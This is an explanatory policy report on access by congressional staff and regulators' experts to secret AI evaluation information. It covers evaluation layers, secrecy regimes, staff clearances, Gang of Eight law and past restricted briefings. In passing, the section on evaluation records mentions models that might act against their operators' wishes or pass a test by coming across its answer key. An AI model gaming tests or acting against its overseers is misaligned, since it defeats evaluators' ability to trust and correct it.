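# Access of Legislative Staff and Regulators' Experts to Secret AI Evaluation Information

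## What AI evaluation information is and how officials get to see it

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Developers and governments evaluate frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, mainly to learn whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, and whether it might act against the wishes of the people running it. Evaluation information includes the scores and logs from these tests, descriptions of the methods, and records of how the testers set up the model. The public sees a small part of this information. Developers withhold much of the rest to protect their business and security, and governments classify some of what their own testers find.

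There are two disputes over hidden evaluation information. In legislatures, people disagree about secret briefings that elected members can attend but their staff cannot. Some think excluding staff weakens scrutiny, while others think it keeps secrets safe. With regulators, the dispute is over how far their technical staff can examine a developer's evaluations, and whether they can understand material that few people outside the company know how to read.

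### Who runs the tests

Most testing happens inside the companies that build the models. In the United States, the government's own testers work in a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The unit was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the unit as industry's main contact in the federal government for testing, and its agreements with developers are voluntary. By May 2026 the unit had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security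 Testing*.

The unit is small and its position is unsettled. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that the unit had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the unit's senior officials to the White House.

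The British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), does similar work with almost six times as much money, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, or about eight times as much, according to the Associated Press. Neither body has direct regulatory powers, but the EU AI Office does. It is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, and it can demand documents from the models' developers.

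The remaining evaluators are outside groups, either nonprofits or companies that sell testing. One nonprofit, METR, measures how long and difficult a task a model can finish on its own. Outside evaluators usually work by agreement with the developer, and the developer decides what they may see and often what they may publish.

### The layers of an evaluation record

Officials who ask to see "the evaluation" of a model may mean any of several things, described here in order from what anyone can download to what few people outside the developer ever read. The order is rough because a company may publish the outline of a safety case but keep every test log private.

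Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model. It summarises the tests, gives the main scores and describes the safeguards. The developer chooses what to include, even from outsiders' findings. Transformer compared OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 with Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models and found that both list vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI but none from CAISI. Someone who reads only the cards cannot tell whether CAISI found nothing or its findings were not published.

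The card summarizes a full report on each set of tests, which includes every task, the score on each, the failures and the testers' doubts about the result. The testers hold this report, and the developer normally has a copy even when an outsider wrote it. Government testers used to publish some of their reports. In June 2026, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

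A transcript is the log of a single run. It records the instructions the model received, the text it wrote, the commands it issued and the results. One evaluation can produce thousands of transcripts, and somebody has to read them to learn why a model passed or failed. A model may fail a hacking task because it lacks the skill, because it refused to try, or because the test software crashed. It may also pass because it came across the answer key. The testers and the developer restrict access to transcripts, partly because they can contain working attack code and partly because they reveal the test questions, which lose their value once a later model has trained on them.

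Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance. Testers write better prompts, give the model tools, let it think longer or try again, and sometimes train it further on similar tasks. The choice of method can greatly change the result. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in twenty attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Officials therefore can't infer much about danger from a low score unless they know the method used. The testers and the developer usually keep the detailed method to themselves, because it could also help an attacker draw out a dangerous ability.

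Safeguards-off results come from versions of the model that lack some or all of their protections. A publicly sold model is trained to refuse certain requests, and often has a separate filter that blocks dangerous exchanges. Tests on that version show what an ordinary user can get, while tests with the protections removed show what the model could do for someone who bypassed them or stole the model. NIST says that developers "frequently" give its testers models with reduced or removed safeguards. The developer and the few testers it has let in hold the results. Published accounts tend to give a conclusion without the details.

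A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts from a claim, for instance that releasing the model will not give a beginner meaningful help with a biological weapon. It then divides that claim into smaller ones that evidence can support, such as that the model lacks the knowledge, or that it has the knowledge but the filters catch the requests and the company would notice an attempt to evade them. Each smaller claim rests on one of the other layers. If the evidence that the model lacks the knowledge is a low test score, the strength of that claim depends on how hard the testers tried to raise the score. The developer writes and holds the safety case, and a regulator sees it where a law or an agreement provides for that.

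The deepest layer of information covers how the model was trained: the data it learned from, what the developer filtered out, how much computing power was used, and which behaviour was rewarded. These details affect how test results should be interpreted. If the training data included the test questions or similar ones, a high score may reflect memory more than ability. If the developer trained the model to behave well in situations resembling the tests, it has weaker grounds for expecting the same behaviour elsewhere. Hardly anyone outside the company sees these details, and inside it often only the teams that did the work know them well.

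Officials may get access to the model itself as well as to documents about it. An examiner with black-box access can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, while one with white-box access can also inspect and alter its internals. Someone who has all the documents but no access to the model cannot rerun any of the tests.

### Classified and proprietary secrecy

Two separate systems keep these layers from readers, and permission under one counts for nothing under the other.

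The government decides what is classified. In the United States, the agency that originates a piece of information sets its level according to the harm that disclosure could do. *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), from Congress's research arm, the Congressional Research Service, gives the three levels: Confidential, where disclosure would cause "damage" to national security; Secret, where the damage would be "serious"; and Top Secret, where it would be "exceptionally grave". To see classified information, a person needs both a security clearance, which is an official finding that they may be trusted with information up to a given level, and a need to know, which means that their duties require this particular information. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* stresses that a clearance makes the holder eligible for access but does not grant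 it on its own.

Some information carries further restrictions beyond the three levels. Sensitive compartmented information, or SCI, covers intelligence sources, methods and processes, and needs separate approval. Special access programs are highly sensitive projects with their own, usually shorter, lists of readers. SCI is likely to matter more for AI, because a report that compares a model's hacking skill with what a foreign intelligence service can already do would draw on material that SCI rules protect.

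A company decides which proprietary information to keep secret. A developer may guard a training method because a rival could copy it, or a test result because an attacker could use it. Trade-secret law helps protect this information as long as it has value from being secret and the company takes reasonable care to keep it so. A security clearance doesn't give anyone a right to read it. Outsiders can get access by contract, as when an evaluator signs a confidentiality agreement; by consent, as when a company sends a regulator more than it has to; or by legal power, such as a subpoena or a statute that obliges the company to answer. CAISI and UK AISI depend on companies' agreement, while the EU AI Office can use its legal powers if a company doesn't agree.

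Which of the two systems applies depends as much on who holds the information as on how dangerous it is. The executive order on classification covers information that the government owns, produces or controls. A developer's own test results, stored on its own servers, are therefore not normally classified, even if they describe a serious cyber weapon. Nuclear weapon design data are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts them separately.

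One document can contain both classified information and information that a developer supplied in confidence. NIST's agreements with developers support testing in classified environments, and a government order has moved US model testing further into classified channels. A report from such a test on an unreleased model might draw on intelligence to describe how an enemy could use the model against a power grid, and also include confidential settings and prompts from the developer. A congressional aide with a Top Secret clearance may still be restricted by the company's terms from seeing those settings and prompts. The developer's engineer already knows them but would need a clearance to read the part based on intelligence.

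Officials can limit the circulation of an unclassified paper by marking it as controlled unclassified information, which does not require the kind of finding that classification does. Congress also uses the marking for information about itself. When the House asked its Sergeant at Arms, the officer in charge of its security, how long staff wait for clearances, the answer was marked this way, according to *FY2027 legislative branch appropriations proposals* (2026) from the American Governance Institute (AGI). AGI is an advocacy group that works for a stronger Congress.

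### How a classified report reaches Congress

Elected members of Congress do not apply for clearances, because their access comes with the office. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a June 2012 Air Force instruction that describes members' clearances as "automatic" on election and covering sensitive compartmented information (SCI) from the start. The House, but not the Senate, requires its members to swear once per Congress not to disclose classified information without authority.

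Elected officials do not automatically get to see every secret file. Under the same Air Force instruction, members of the defence committees could see all but a few of the Defense Department's special access programs, while other members needed the department to agree after consulting the senior members of those committees. Committees also control access to the material they hold. On the House intelligence committee, the chair, in consultation with the senior minority member, may let a representative from outside the committee read a document in full, show only part of it, offer a briefing instead, or refuse. The committee also sets rules on whether the representative may bring cleared staff or take notes, and the executive branch can ask for tighter limits. For certain covert operations, the law allows notice to be limited to the Gang of Eight, who are the party leaders and senior intelligence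 committee members of both chambers.

The process is longer for staff. A committee aide needs the committee chair as a sponsor, and a personal aide needs the employing member. In the House, the member writes to the Sergeant at Arms, while Senate requests go to the Office of Senate Security. The *United States Senate Manual, 106th Congress* records that this office works under the policy direction of both party leaders. A background investigation and a decision follow. AGI says this can take a year or more, and that executive-branch staff often get through faster and may receive interim access while they wait. House aides cannot have interim clearances. Once cleared, an aide signs a nondisclosure agreement and attends a security briefing before seeing anything.

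Access to SCI requires a further approval but no second investigation, because, according to AGI, the investigation is the same for Top Secret and for Top Secret with SCI (TS/SCI).

The last requirement for access is a need to know, which is decided separately for each document. In practice, the agency holding the material makes the first decision. *A primer on congressional staff clearances*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), cites a government booklet that gives the decision to whoever holds the information. Even Senator Chris Murphy's proposal to clear more Senate aides, reprinted in the primer's appendix, explicitly preserves the agency's determination. The agency can therefore refuse a fully cleared aide's request for a test report on an AI model on the grounds that the subject lies outside the aide's duties.

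Security rules also limit where staff can read classified material. The House allows Top Secret material to be stored only in a sensitive compartmented information facility, a room that security officials have certified as protected against intrusion and eavesdropping. Senators may not keep such material in their personal offices, and nobody may discuss anything above Secret there. An aide who wants to check a claim in a classified report against published research has to remember the claim, leave the room and look it up without revealing it in the search.

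### Which aides can hold a clearance

Most of the entries below come from the Congressional Research Service's May 2026 account. The entries on SCI for Senate personal staff and for committee staff come from other sources.

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor for committee staff | Committee chair | Committee chair |
| SCI for committee staff | Open to some | Open to some |
| Cleared personal staff | At most two per member | At most two per senator, with one more for senators on five national-security panels |
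| SCI for personal staff | Barred | One aide per senator since 2021 |
| Aides shared between a committee and a member | Count as personal staff | Count as personal staff |

Under the rule in the last row, a House aide who splits the week between a committee and a member's office counts as personal staff and so cannot have access to SCI. The Senate has some exceptions to its limits. Each senator may also have one cleared fellow or official on loan from the executive branch and one cleared system administrator, and either party leader can waive the caps.

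Before 2021, senators' personal aides could hold a Top Secret clearance but not SCI, which the Senate reserved for leadership staff and the staff of certain committees. Murphy counted about 280 Senate staffers with SCI clearance, but only 37 of the 100 senators had access to one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Classified Access Opposed by McConnell Gets Renewed Senate Push*. In November 2021, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer told Democratic senators at a lunch that each senator could now have one aide with TS/SCI clearance, on top of existing allocations. The Hill's *Senates’ personal office staffers to get top security clearance* (2021) attributed this account to Politico, which cited people familiar with the conversation. *Senate Personal Offices Now Allowed a Staffer With TS/SCI Clearance* (2021), from the congressional newsletter First Branch Forecast, described the change more carefully,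 saying that the chosen aide becomes eligible to apply.

The Congressional Research Service does not list this change, but its section on the Senate relies on a security manual last revised in November 2020, a year before Schumer spoke. AGI treated the rule as in force in March 2026. It very probably is, but the evidence is press reports and an advocacy group's description, not the text of the rule.

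In 2004 the Senate voted 79 to 6 for a resolution that gave each member of its intelligence committee a designated aide on the committee's payroll, with the same access to files as other committee staff, subject to the chair and vice chair's decision. A broader statute, Section 4332 of the U.S. Code, gives the privileges of professional committee staff, including access to sessions and files, to aides whom senators designate for their committee work. A committee may choose to admit only one such aide per senator at a time, and may require a security clearance when the material is classified.

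The House has no equivalent for SCI. Members of its intelligence committee cannot have a personal aide with TS/SCI clearance, even if the aide already holds it from earlier government service or the military reserves. First Branch Forecast's *Clearances, Compensation, and Censure* (2021) noted this restriction when the Senate changed course, and AGI described the same one in 2026. The House Armed Services Committee, however, lets each member name one personal aide and an alternate, both with Top Secret clearances, who may see the committee's classified material if they need to know it.

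These rules were developed mainly for defence and intelligence, and they do not fully fit AI testing. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, but the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees the department, is not one of the five Senate panels whose members get an additional cleared aide. Those panels are Armed Services, Foreign Relations, Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, and the Appropriations subcommittees for defence and foreign operations. A senator on the Commerce Committee who wants help with an SCI report on a model can turn to the one personal aide the 2021 change allows, if that aide has been cleared, or to any cleared staff the committee chair has sponsored. A representative on the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST, can turn only to cleared staff sponsored by the committee chair.

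## Should secret briefings be limited to elected members?

Officials can close a secret briefing to staff, even to aides with security clearances. Some people would keep staff out, and others would let them in. A third group would admit only a few committee specialists or one aide per member, or would leave technical advice to an expert office shared by all of Congress. Most of the argument so far has been about spying and covert operations, but Congress and the agencies would bring the habits they formed there to a secret report on an AI model.

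### The case for members only

Anyone who knows a secret may reveal it, on purpose or by mistake, so a briefer who wants to keep it tells as few people as possible. The Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (2013) quotes a senior Republican on the Senate intelligence committee, who said in 1980, "The more people you tell, the more danger there is of losing life." It also quotes Leon Panetta, who wrote before he took over the CIA that where disclosure would put lives at risk, it "may be prudent" to tell only the leaders of the two intelligence committees. James Clapper, before he became Director of National Intelligence, said he would do so in "certain rare circumstances". Panetta and Clapper were describing exceptions, and they were discussing how many members to tell, not whether to tell staff.

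An aide adds proportionally less to the risk of a leak when more people already know the secret. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows a secret has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it. If only the Gang of Eight knew, the chance of a leak would be about 0.8%, and giving each of them one aide would double it to about 1.6%. But many executive branch officials usually know a secret before it reaches Congress. If 200 officials also know, the same eight aides raise the chance from about 18.8% to about 19.4%. The members of Congress who negotiated the 1991 revision of the covert-action law seem to have had this in mind, since they expected the executive branch to limit knowledge just as strictly among its own people.

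Supporters of members-only briefings can also argue that members are more accountable to the public than aides are. Voters can remove a member who mishandles a secret, but not an aide, whom they did not choose and probably can't name.

Officials may also speak more candidly to a handful of senior politicians than to a full room. If Congress insists on admitting staff, officials may say less or hold no briefing at all. The history of the Gang of Eight gives this argument some support. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter told neither intelligence committee in advance about the attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, because he feared a leak. Senator Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, was furious, but he suggested that future presidents tell a group of five or seven, so that "at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". Congress created the Gang of Eight procedure later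 that year.

President Carter did once choose silence over a wide briefing. But the law at the time required reports on CIA covert operations to as many as eight committees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013). His silence suggests that a president may balk at telling eight committees, but it is much weaker evidence that a president would balk at telling eight leaders with one aide each.

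In 2019, Senator Chris Murphy tried to let every senator have an aide cleared for SCI. Majority Leader Mitch McConnell opposed the change, and Murphy told Bloomberg Government that McConnell never explained why. Mandy Smithberger of POGO argued that party leaders already have cleared staff and would only lose power by giving other senators the same help. She was campaigning for the change, so her account of its opponents' motives is not neutral.

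### What the Gang of Eight law requires

The legal model for a members-only briefing is Section 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which governs covert action. A covert action is a government activity meant to influence conditions abroad while hiding the American role. The President must approve each one in a written "finding" and normally report it to both intelligence committees before it starts. If he determines that "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" make it essential to limit access, he may instead report to eight congressional leaders, plus any others he chooses to include.

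To use this exception, the President must give the eight members his reasons in writing. He must also tell the other members of the two committees that he has made a restricted notification and describe it in general terms. Within 180 days, he must either give both full committees access to the finding or give the eight a written statement of why he still cannot.

The section does not mention staff. It lists only members as people to whom the President may report, so an administration can argue that the law is meant to exclude everyone else. But the section does not ban members from bringing a cleared aide or consulting one afterwards. The Congressional Research Service concluded that "arguably" no statute restricts how the committee leaders share such information with their committees, and that apparently none sets procedures for access by cleared committee staff. The Federation of American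 Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* took this to mean that the limits on sharing are more a convention than a binding rule. That reading is reasonable, though it relies on what the statute leaves out.

The 1991 act that added the current covert-action section also has a provision on missing American military personnel, which directs the intelligence committees to share certain information, on request, with other members and "appropriately cleared staff". Congress knew how to include aides when it wanted to, so a supporter of members-only briefings could argue that Congress deliberately left them out of the covert-action section. An opponent could reply that the missing-personnel provision covers what committees do with information once they have it, which the covert-action section hardly regulates.

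Past practice suggests that excluding staff is a choice. Before Congress set up its intelligence committees in the mid-1970s, officials who gave restricted briefings commonly admitted one or two senior aides along with the committee leaders. Later, committee staff directors sometimes attended "Gang of Four" briefings, informal sessions for the four leaders of the intelligence committees on sensitive intelligence other than covert action. But Representative Silvestre Reyes, a former chair of the House committee, said that under President George W. Bush he could not bring a lawyer or a subject expert, and that the administration and the intelligence agencies "called the shots".

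Congress meant to make these decisions itself. The senators who sponsored the 1980 law expected the two committees to write procedures for passing on what the eight leaders learned. The committees' rules do not seem to contain any, and members who took part said that any procedures that existed came from the executive branch. In 2009 the House intelligence committee voted to give the committees control over who attends. The White House threatened a veto, and Congress settled for the written reasons and the 180-day limit.

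The Gang of Eight law, Section 3093, applies to few AI evaluations. When CAISI tests a model's hacking ability, it is not trying to influence events in another country, so the test is not a covert action and the law gives no authority to restrict the results to eight people. The law also excludes activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence. An agency that wanted a small audience for an AI report would have to rely on the general rules on classification and need to know, or on a Gang of Four briefing, which has no basis in statute.

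### The case for cleared staff in the room

Representative Jane Harman, who attended Gang of Eight briefings as the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, complained to President Bush in 2006 that members "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel", or discuss the matter with committee colleagues. Those are most of the ways a person checks a claim. A member who hears a briefing once and leaves without notes has trouble comparing it with last year's account or noticing later that an answer didn't address the question.

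Technical subjects make this worse. Suppose an official tells a group of members that an AI model scored poorly on a hacking test. A member would need to ask how many attempts the testers allowed, whether they had removed the safeguards, and whether the model failed or refused to try. Few members have the background to think of these questions in the meeting, and most have several other meetings that day. An aide who reads evaluations for a living could write the questions beforehand and notice when an answer was incomplete.

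In *Written Testimony*, Representative Susan Davis (2019), a member of the House Armed Services Committee, told appropriators that she relied on her own staff for research and as a sounding board but could not use them for sensitive compartmented information (SCI). She said the government often shared such material with foreign partners, while her vetted American aides could not see it.

People on this side also point out that the government vets aides but not members. After Representative Randy "Duke" Cunningham was convicted of taking bribes, his colleague Steve Buyer proposed requiring clearances for members of the two House panels on which Cunningham had served, the intelligence committee and the defence appropriations subcommittee. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Clearances Proposed for Some House Members* objected that this would let the executive branch decide who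 could sit on the committees that oversee it. The objection is a good one, but it means that the reason for not vetting members is constitutional, and not that anyone has found them more trustworthy than their staff.

Supporters of staff access compare the number of aides with the number of people already cleared. Davis cited a count of 1,194,962 people with access to Top Secret information in October 2017. One more aide for each of the 435 representatives would have added about 0.04%. This is a fair answer to the concern that clearing more aides would greatly enlarge the cleared population, but it doesn't settle the risk to a particular report, which only a small fraction of those people would ever see.

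### The 2026 surveillance debate

Aides and members made the same complaints in 2026, when Congress argued over renewing Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, and in the process it picks up those of Americans too. "How am I supposed to advise my boss on what to do?" a senior congressional aide asked in NOTUS's *'We Don't Have the Full Picture'*. The aide could not see why hundreds of thousands of people in the executive branch could hold clearances and House staff could not. (House aides can hold them, but personal aides cannot have SCI.)

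Senator Ron Wyden (2026), the longest-serving member of either intelligence committee, wrote to colleagues on 13 April that many members had been "left in the dark" about an opinion of the secret surveillance court and a secret legal interpretation affecting Americans' privacy. The court had found major compliance problems the month before. Wyden was leaving a classified letter about the interpretation with House Security for members and cleared staff to read.

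The court's opinion raised the kind of question a technical aide could help answer. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) reports that the opinion concerned "filtering tools", which analysts had used to narrow down the collected data without searching for a particular target, and so without the oversight that such a search brings. To decide whether this was a technicality or a way round the law, a member would have to know how the tools worked and how they differed from an ordinary search. Some press accounts confused the opinion with the separate secret interpretation, which suggests that the subject was hard to follow from outside.

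The intelligence committee's chair and vice chair asked the administration to publish the opinion by 15 May, but it refused. In a second letter, on 3 June, Wyden (2026) told senators that he had described the findings in a classified letter at Senate Security, and urged them and their cleared staff to read it before voting. If the letters contained SCI, a senator could send a cleared personal aide to read the one at Senate Security, but a representative could not have sent an aide to read the earlier letter.

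These complaints show that people in both chambers felt badly informed, but they don't show that cleared aides would have changed the result. Section 702 lapsed in June. Grayer, Kim and DeChalus (2026), in *FISA*, reported that the parties had been "on the cusp" of an extension until President Trump chose Bill Pulte, who had no known national-security experience, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Wyden mainly objected that the government kept facts from members and the public, and more clearances for staff would not have made the administration publish the opinion.

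A 2024 law lets designated aides attend the secret surveillance court's proceedings on behalf of certain members, under procedures set by the Attorney General. Because these aides can attend without the member, the law is hard to reconcile with the idea that only elected people should hear secrets first-hand. *Amendment to H.R. 8035* (Roy, 2026) proposed that aides also be able to attend alongside members, and that the court place no restriction on members or aides that it did not also place on the Justice Department.

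Outsiders can't easily check how closed an ordinary briefing is. While Edward Snowden's leaks about government surveillance were in the news, Talking Points Memo reported that the Senate intelligence committee had forbidden its former general counsel to describe how classified briefings worked, including what members could ask. She had not proposed to reveal anything said in them.

### Who answers for an aide

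Under the accountability argument, an aide in a briefing is an extra person whom nobody elected. The Supreme Court took a different view of aides in *Gravel v. United States* (1972). In June 1971 Senator Mike Gravel convened a subcommittee, read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and placed the rest in the record. A grand jury investigating the leak subpoenaed his aide Leonard Rodberg. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members from questioning outside Congress about their legislative work, and Gravel argued that it protected Rodberg too.

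The Court largely agreed, by five votes to four. It held that the clause covers an aide for any act that would be protected if the member had done it personally. The majority reasoned that members of a modern legislature cannot do their work without aides, and that the law must treat aides as their "alter egos". The protection belongs to the member, and the aide can claim it only on the member's behalf. The protection did not cover arranging for a private publisher to print the papers, because that was not legislative work.

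If an aide is legally an extension of the member, an elected person can be held responsible for the aide's conduct. The member chose the aide, can dismiss the aide, and can lose an election over what the aide did. That weakens the accountability argument considerably. But *Gravel* is about immunity from questioning and gives aides no right to see secrets, so an official can accept the whole judgment and still refuse them access.

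The case extends legal protection to staff who help to put classified papers into a public record, which might also alarm someone who favours members-only briefings. But Gravel himself decided to disclose the papers, and a members-only rule would have let him in. The judgment does not protect an aide who passes a secret to a reporter, because leaking to the press is not a legislative act.

### The options in between

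One compromise is to admit committee staff and keep personal aides out. Committee staff are fewer and more specialised, and some already have SCI access. The weakness is that most members must take advice from people they did not choose. In the House intelligence committee, the chair and the senior minority member hire the staff. In The Intercept's *House Intel Panel Pushes for Staff Access to Classified Information* (2016), Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists argued that this reduced members' independence. Eight members of the committee had just asked for their own cleared aides and for $125,000 to help process the clearances.

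Adam Schiff, then the committee's senior Democrat, supported them but suggested copying the Senate intelligence committee, which puts each member's chosen aide on its own payroll. Members would get an adviser they trusted, and the committee would keep control over access and handling. This arrangement looks sensible for a secret AI evaluation, provided the committee that receives the report has jurisdiction over AI and its members choose aides who can understand it.

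Another compromise is one cleared personal aide per member, which the Senate has allowed since 2021. Proposals for the House differ mainly in how many members would qualify. POGO's *Need for Expanded Clearances for Congressional Staffers* would start with members of key committees that depend on classified information, and would upgrade the clearance of one of the two aides already allowed to hold Top Secret. According to First Branch Forecast, the advocacy group Demand Progress wanted to extend eligibility to every member who sits on a committee. The narrower plan would give fewer people access, but it could leave out the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST. Under either plan, a personal aide who covers defence, trade and immigration might be able to attend an AI briefing but lack the expertise to know what to ask.

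A shared expert office would deal with that problem. Congress created one, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw its work, so no single chair controlled it. OTA could handle secret material, and it wrote its study of President Reagan's missile-defence programme in a classified version for Congress and an unclassified one for the public. The closest equivalent today is the science and technology team that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, set up in 2019. Some GAO posts require a security clearance, according to the Congressional Research Service.

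A shared office needs only a few cleared specialists to serve hundreds of members, and it can keep them when members lose their seats. But studies by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) often took more than a year, which is too slow for a model that a developer plans to release next month. An outside analyst also can't tell a member how the findings bear on a bill she is sponsoring or on her district. A shared office could prepare members for a briefing and check the claims afterwards, but someone would still have to decide who attends the briefing with them.

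### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is over two questions of fact. The first is whether members can scrutinise officials on their own. Those who think so point out that members can take their concerns to the President and to congressional leaders, and can use the budget to stop a programme. Peter Hoekstra, a former Republican chair of the House intelligence committee, said he had complained to President Bush at least once and got a policy changed. But members have to notice a problem before they can complain about it. To cut funding for a secret programme, they would also normally have to tell enough colleagues about it to win a vote.

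The second question is whether staff leak secrets, and whether they do so more often than the members and officials who already know them. If staff rarely leak, the main reason for excluding them is weak, though officials who fear leaks might still refuse to brief them. If staff leak often, briefing even a very useful aide may not be worth the risk when the secret is a working method for attacking a power grid.

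## What happened when legislators were briefed without their staff

The fullest record of restricted briefings comes from the decade after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Bush administration kept a surveillance programme and an interrogation programme from most of Congress, and investigators later compared what officials had told members with what was in the files. In the same period, members were supposed to be able to read a secret document before voting on the Iraq war and another before voting on phone records. Most senators seem not to have read the Iraq document, and many representatives never learned that the phone records document existed.

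### Warrantless surveillance

Weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to collect certain calls and emails into and out of the United States without a court order. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act normally required one. On 25 October 2001, White House officials and the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed the senior Republican and senior Democrat on each of the House and Senate intelligence committees, four members in all. The main official history, the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), was written by the inspectors general of the Justice Department, the Defense Department, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It gives the NSA's count of about 49 briefings for members and their staff by January 2007.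 Only 17 of them took place before the press exposed the programme in December 2005.

Representative Jane Harman attended many of these meetings and described them in the Los Angeles Times' *What the CIA didn't say*. Hayden took the members through slides on how the programme worked, and officials assured them that it was legal and effective. Nobody from the Justice Department was there. Some of the department's leaders nearly resigned over the programme in 2004, but Harman recalled hearing only of a "glitch" in the approval process. She could not do her own research, and it did not occur to her that the programme ran entirely outside FISA. Harman wrote this in July 2009, after the inspectors general had criticised the programme's legal basis. In December 2005 she had called the programme essential to national security, so hindsight probably influenced her later account.

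Senator Jay Rockefeller's handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney does not have this weakness. Rockefeller became the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee in January 2003, but his staff told UPI (2005) that officials did not brief him on the programme until 17 July. He wrote to Cheney that day, saying that the programme raised "profound oversight issues" and that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer. Because he could not consult staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". The national-security blog emptywheel transcribed the letter in *Jane Harman v Jello Jay* (2008). Media Matters (2006), a group that monitors conservative media, also quoted his complaint that he needed more information and expert help.

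Rockefeller wrote the letter more than two years before the programme became public, so the later scandal could not have influenced his account, but he chose when to release the letter. The committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, told The Washington Times (2005) that he could not recall Rockefeller objecting at any of the many briefings they attended together, and that Rockefeller had often told Cheney he supported the programme. Roberts said that a senator has real power over the executive branch and that "feigning helplessness" is not part of it.

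Roberts had a point, since Rockefeller could have raised his doubts with him and their two House counterparts. But they had all heard the same presentation at the same meeting and had no better means of checking it. The letter is strong evidence that a senior member could not assess a technical programme alone, but weaker evidence that an aide would have led him to oppose it, since he seems not to have pursued the matter further for more than two years.

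The briefings also gave the administration some political cover, because members who could not evaluate the programme ended up sharing some of the responsibility for it. After the programme was exposed, President Bush and his advisers suggested that Congress had vetted it. Several Democrats replied that they had never approved it, as CBS News' *Dems Say They Never OK'd Spy Plan* reported.

### The CIA's interrogation programme

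In 2002 the CIA began using what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques" on prisoners in secret detention. These techniques included waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a restrained person's covered face to produce the sensation of drowning, and keeping prisoners awake for up to 180 hours. The CIA told congressional leaders about the techniques that September, after it had started using them.

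Congressional aides attended most of the CIA's early briefings on enhanced interrogation, although these are often described as members-only. The CIA's *Member Briefings on Enhanced Interrogation Techniques (EITs)* (2009) has 40 entries, 18 of them from before 6 September 2006, when President Bush publicly acknowledged the programme. These earlier entries cover 13 members, and at least one aide appears in 13 of the 18 entries. Most of the aides were senior committee staff, usually one to three at a time. The great majority of members, and the specialists who worked for them, knew nothing about the programme. By the end of 2007, at least 68 members had been briefed, according to JURIST's *Documents reveal CIA briefed lawmakers on enhanced interrogation techniques* (2010).

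The list contains mistakes. It names Porter Goss as a House committee member in March 2005, when he was running the CIA. It also places one Democratic aide at a July 2004 briefing, although he had left the Senate that April, according to emptywheel's *The CIA's Comedy of Briefing List Errors*. But other records also show that aides attended briefings. The CIA's *Memorandum for the Record* (2004) lists committee staff among those present when the agency's inspector general presented his report on interrogations to House leaders.

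Nancy Pelosi's case shows how hard it was to establish afterwards what officials had said. She attended one briefing, on 4 September 2002, with Goss and two aides. The CIA's list describes the subject as techniques that "had been employed" on the prisoner Abu Zubaydah. In *Pelosi Statement on Congressional Briefings on Enhanced Interrogation Techniques* (2009), she maintained that officials had described only techniques they were considering for future use. Roll Call's *Pelosi Aide Reportedly Present at CIA Briefing* (2009) reports that Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director, warned Congress that the list rested on old memoranda and on notes of people's "best recollections". Nobody could settle the matter even though two aides had attended, and an agreed written record would probably have helped more than a third aide.

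Members who had doubts could do little about them. In February 2003 CIA officials told Goss and Harman that they planned to destroy videotapes of interrogations. Harman told the Los Angeles Times (*Leaders were told of CIA's methods*) that she had written to the agency calling this a "bad idea". The CIA destroyed the tapes in November 2005, one day after the Senate voted down a proposal for an independent commission that might have asked for them. According to the CIA's list, three aides had attended Harman's briefing, so she had people to advise her, but she had no power to stop the agency and no way to object in public without revealing a secret.

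Senator Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate committee in 2002, asked for more information and got no answer. CIA officials noted among themselves that he would leave the committee in January. Senior aides did see some important papers. In June 2004 the Senate committee's two leaders and their staff directors received the inspector general's critical review of the programme, which included details of waterboarding and an attached Justice Department legal opinion. The committee's narrative records this, and emptywheel's *Rockefeller to Politico Read the Damn SSCI Narrative Already* (2009) reprints the passage.

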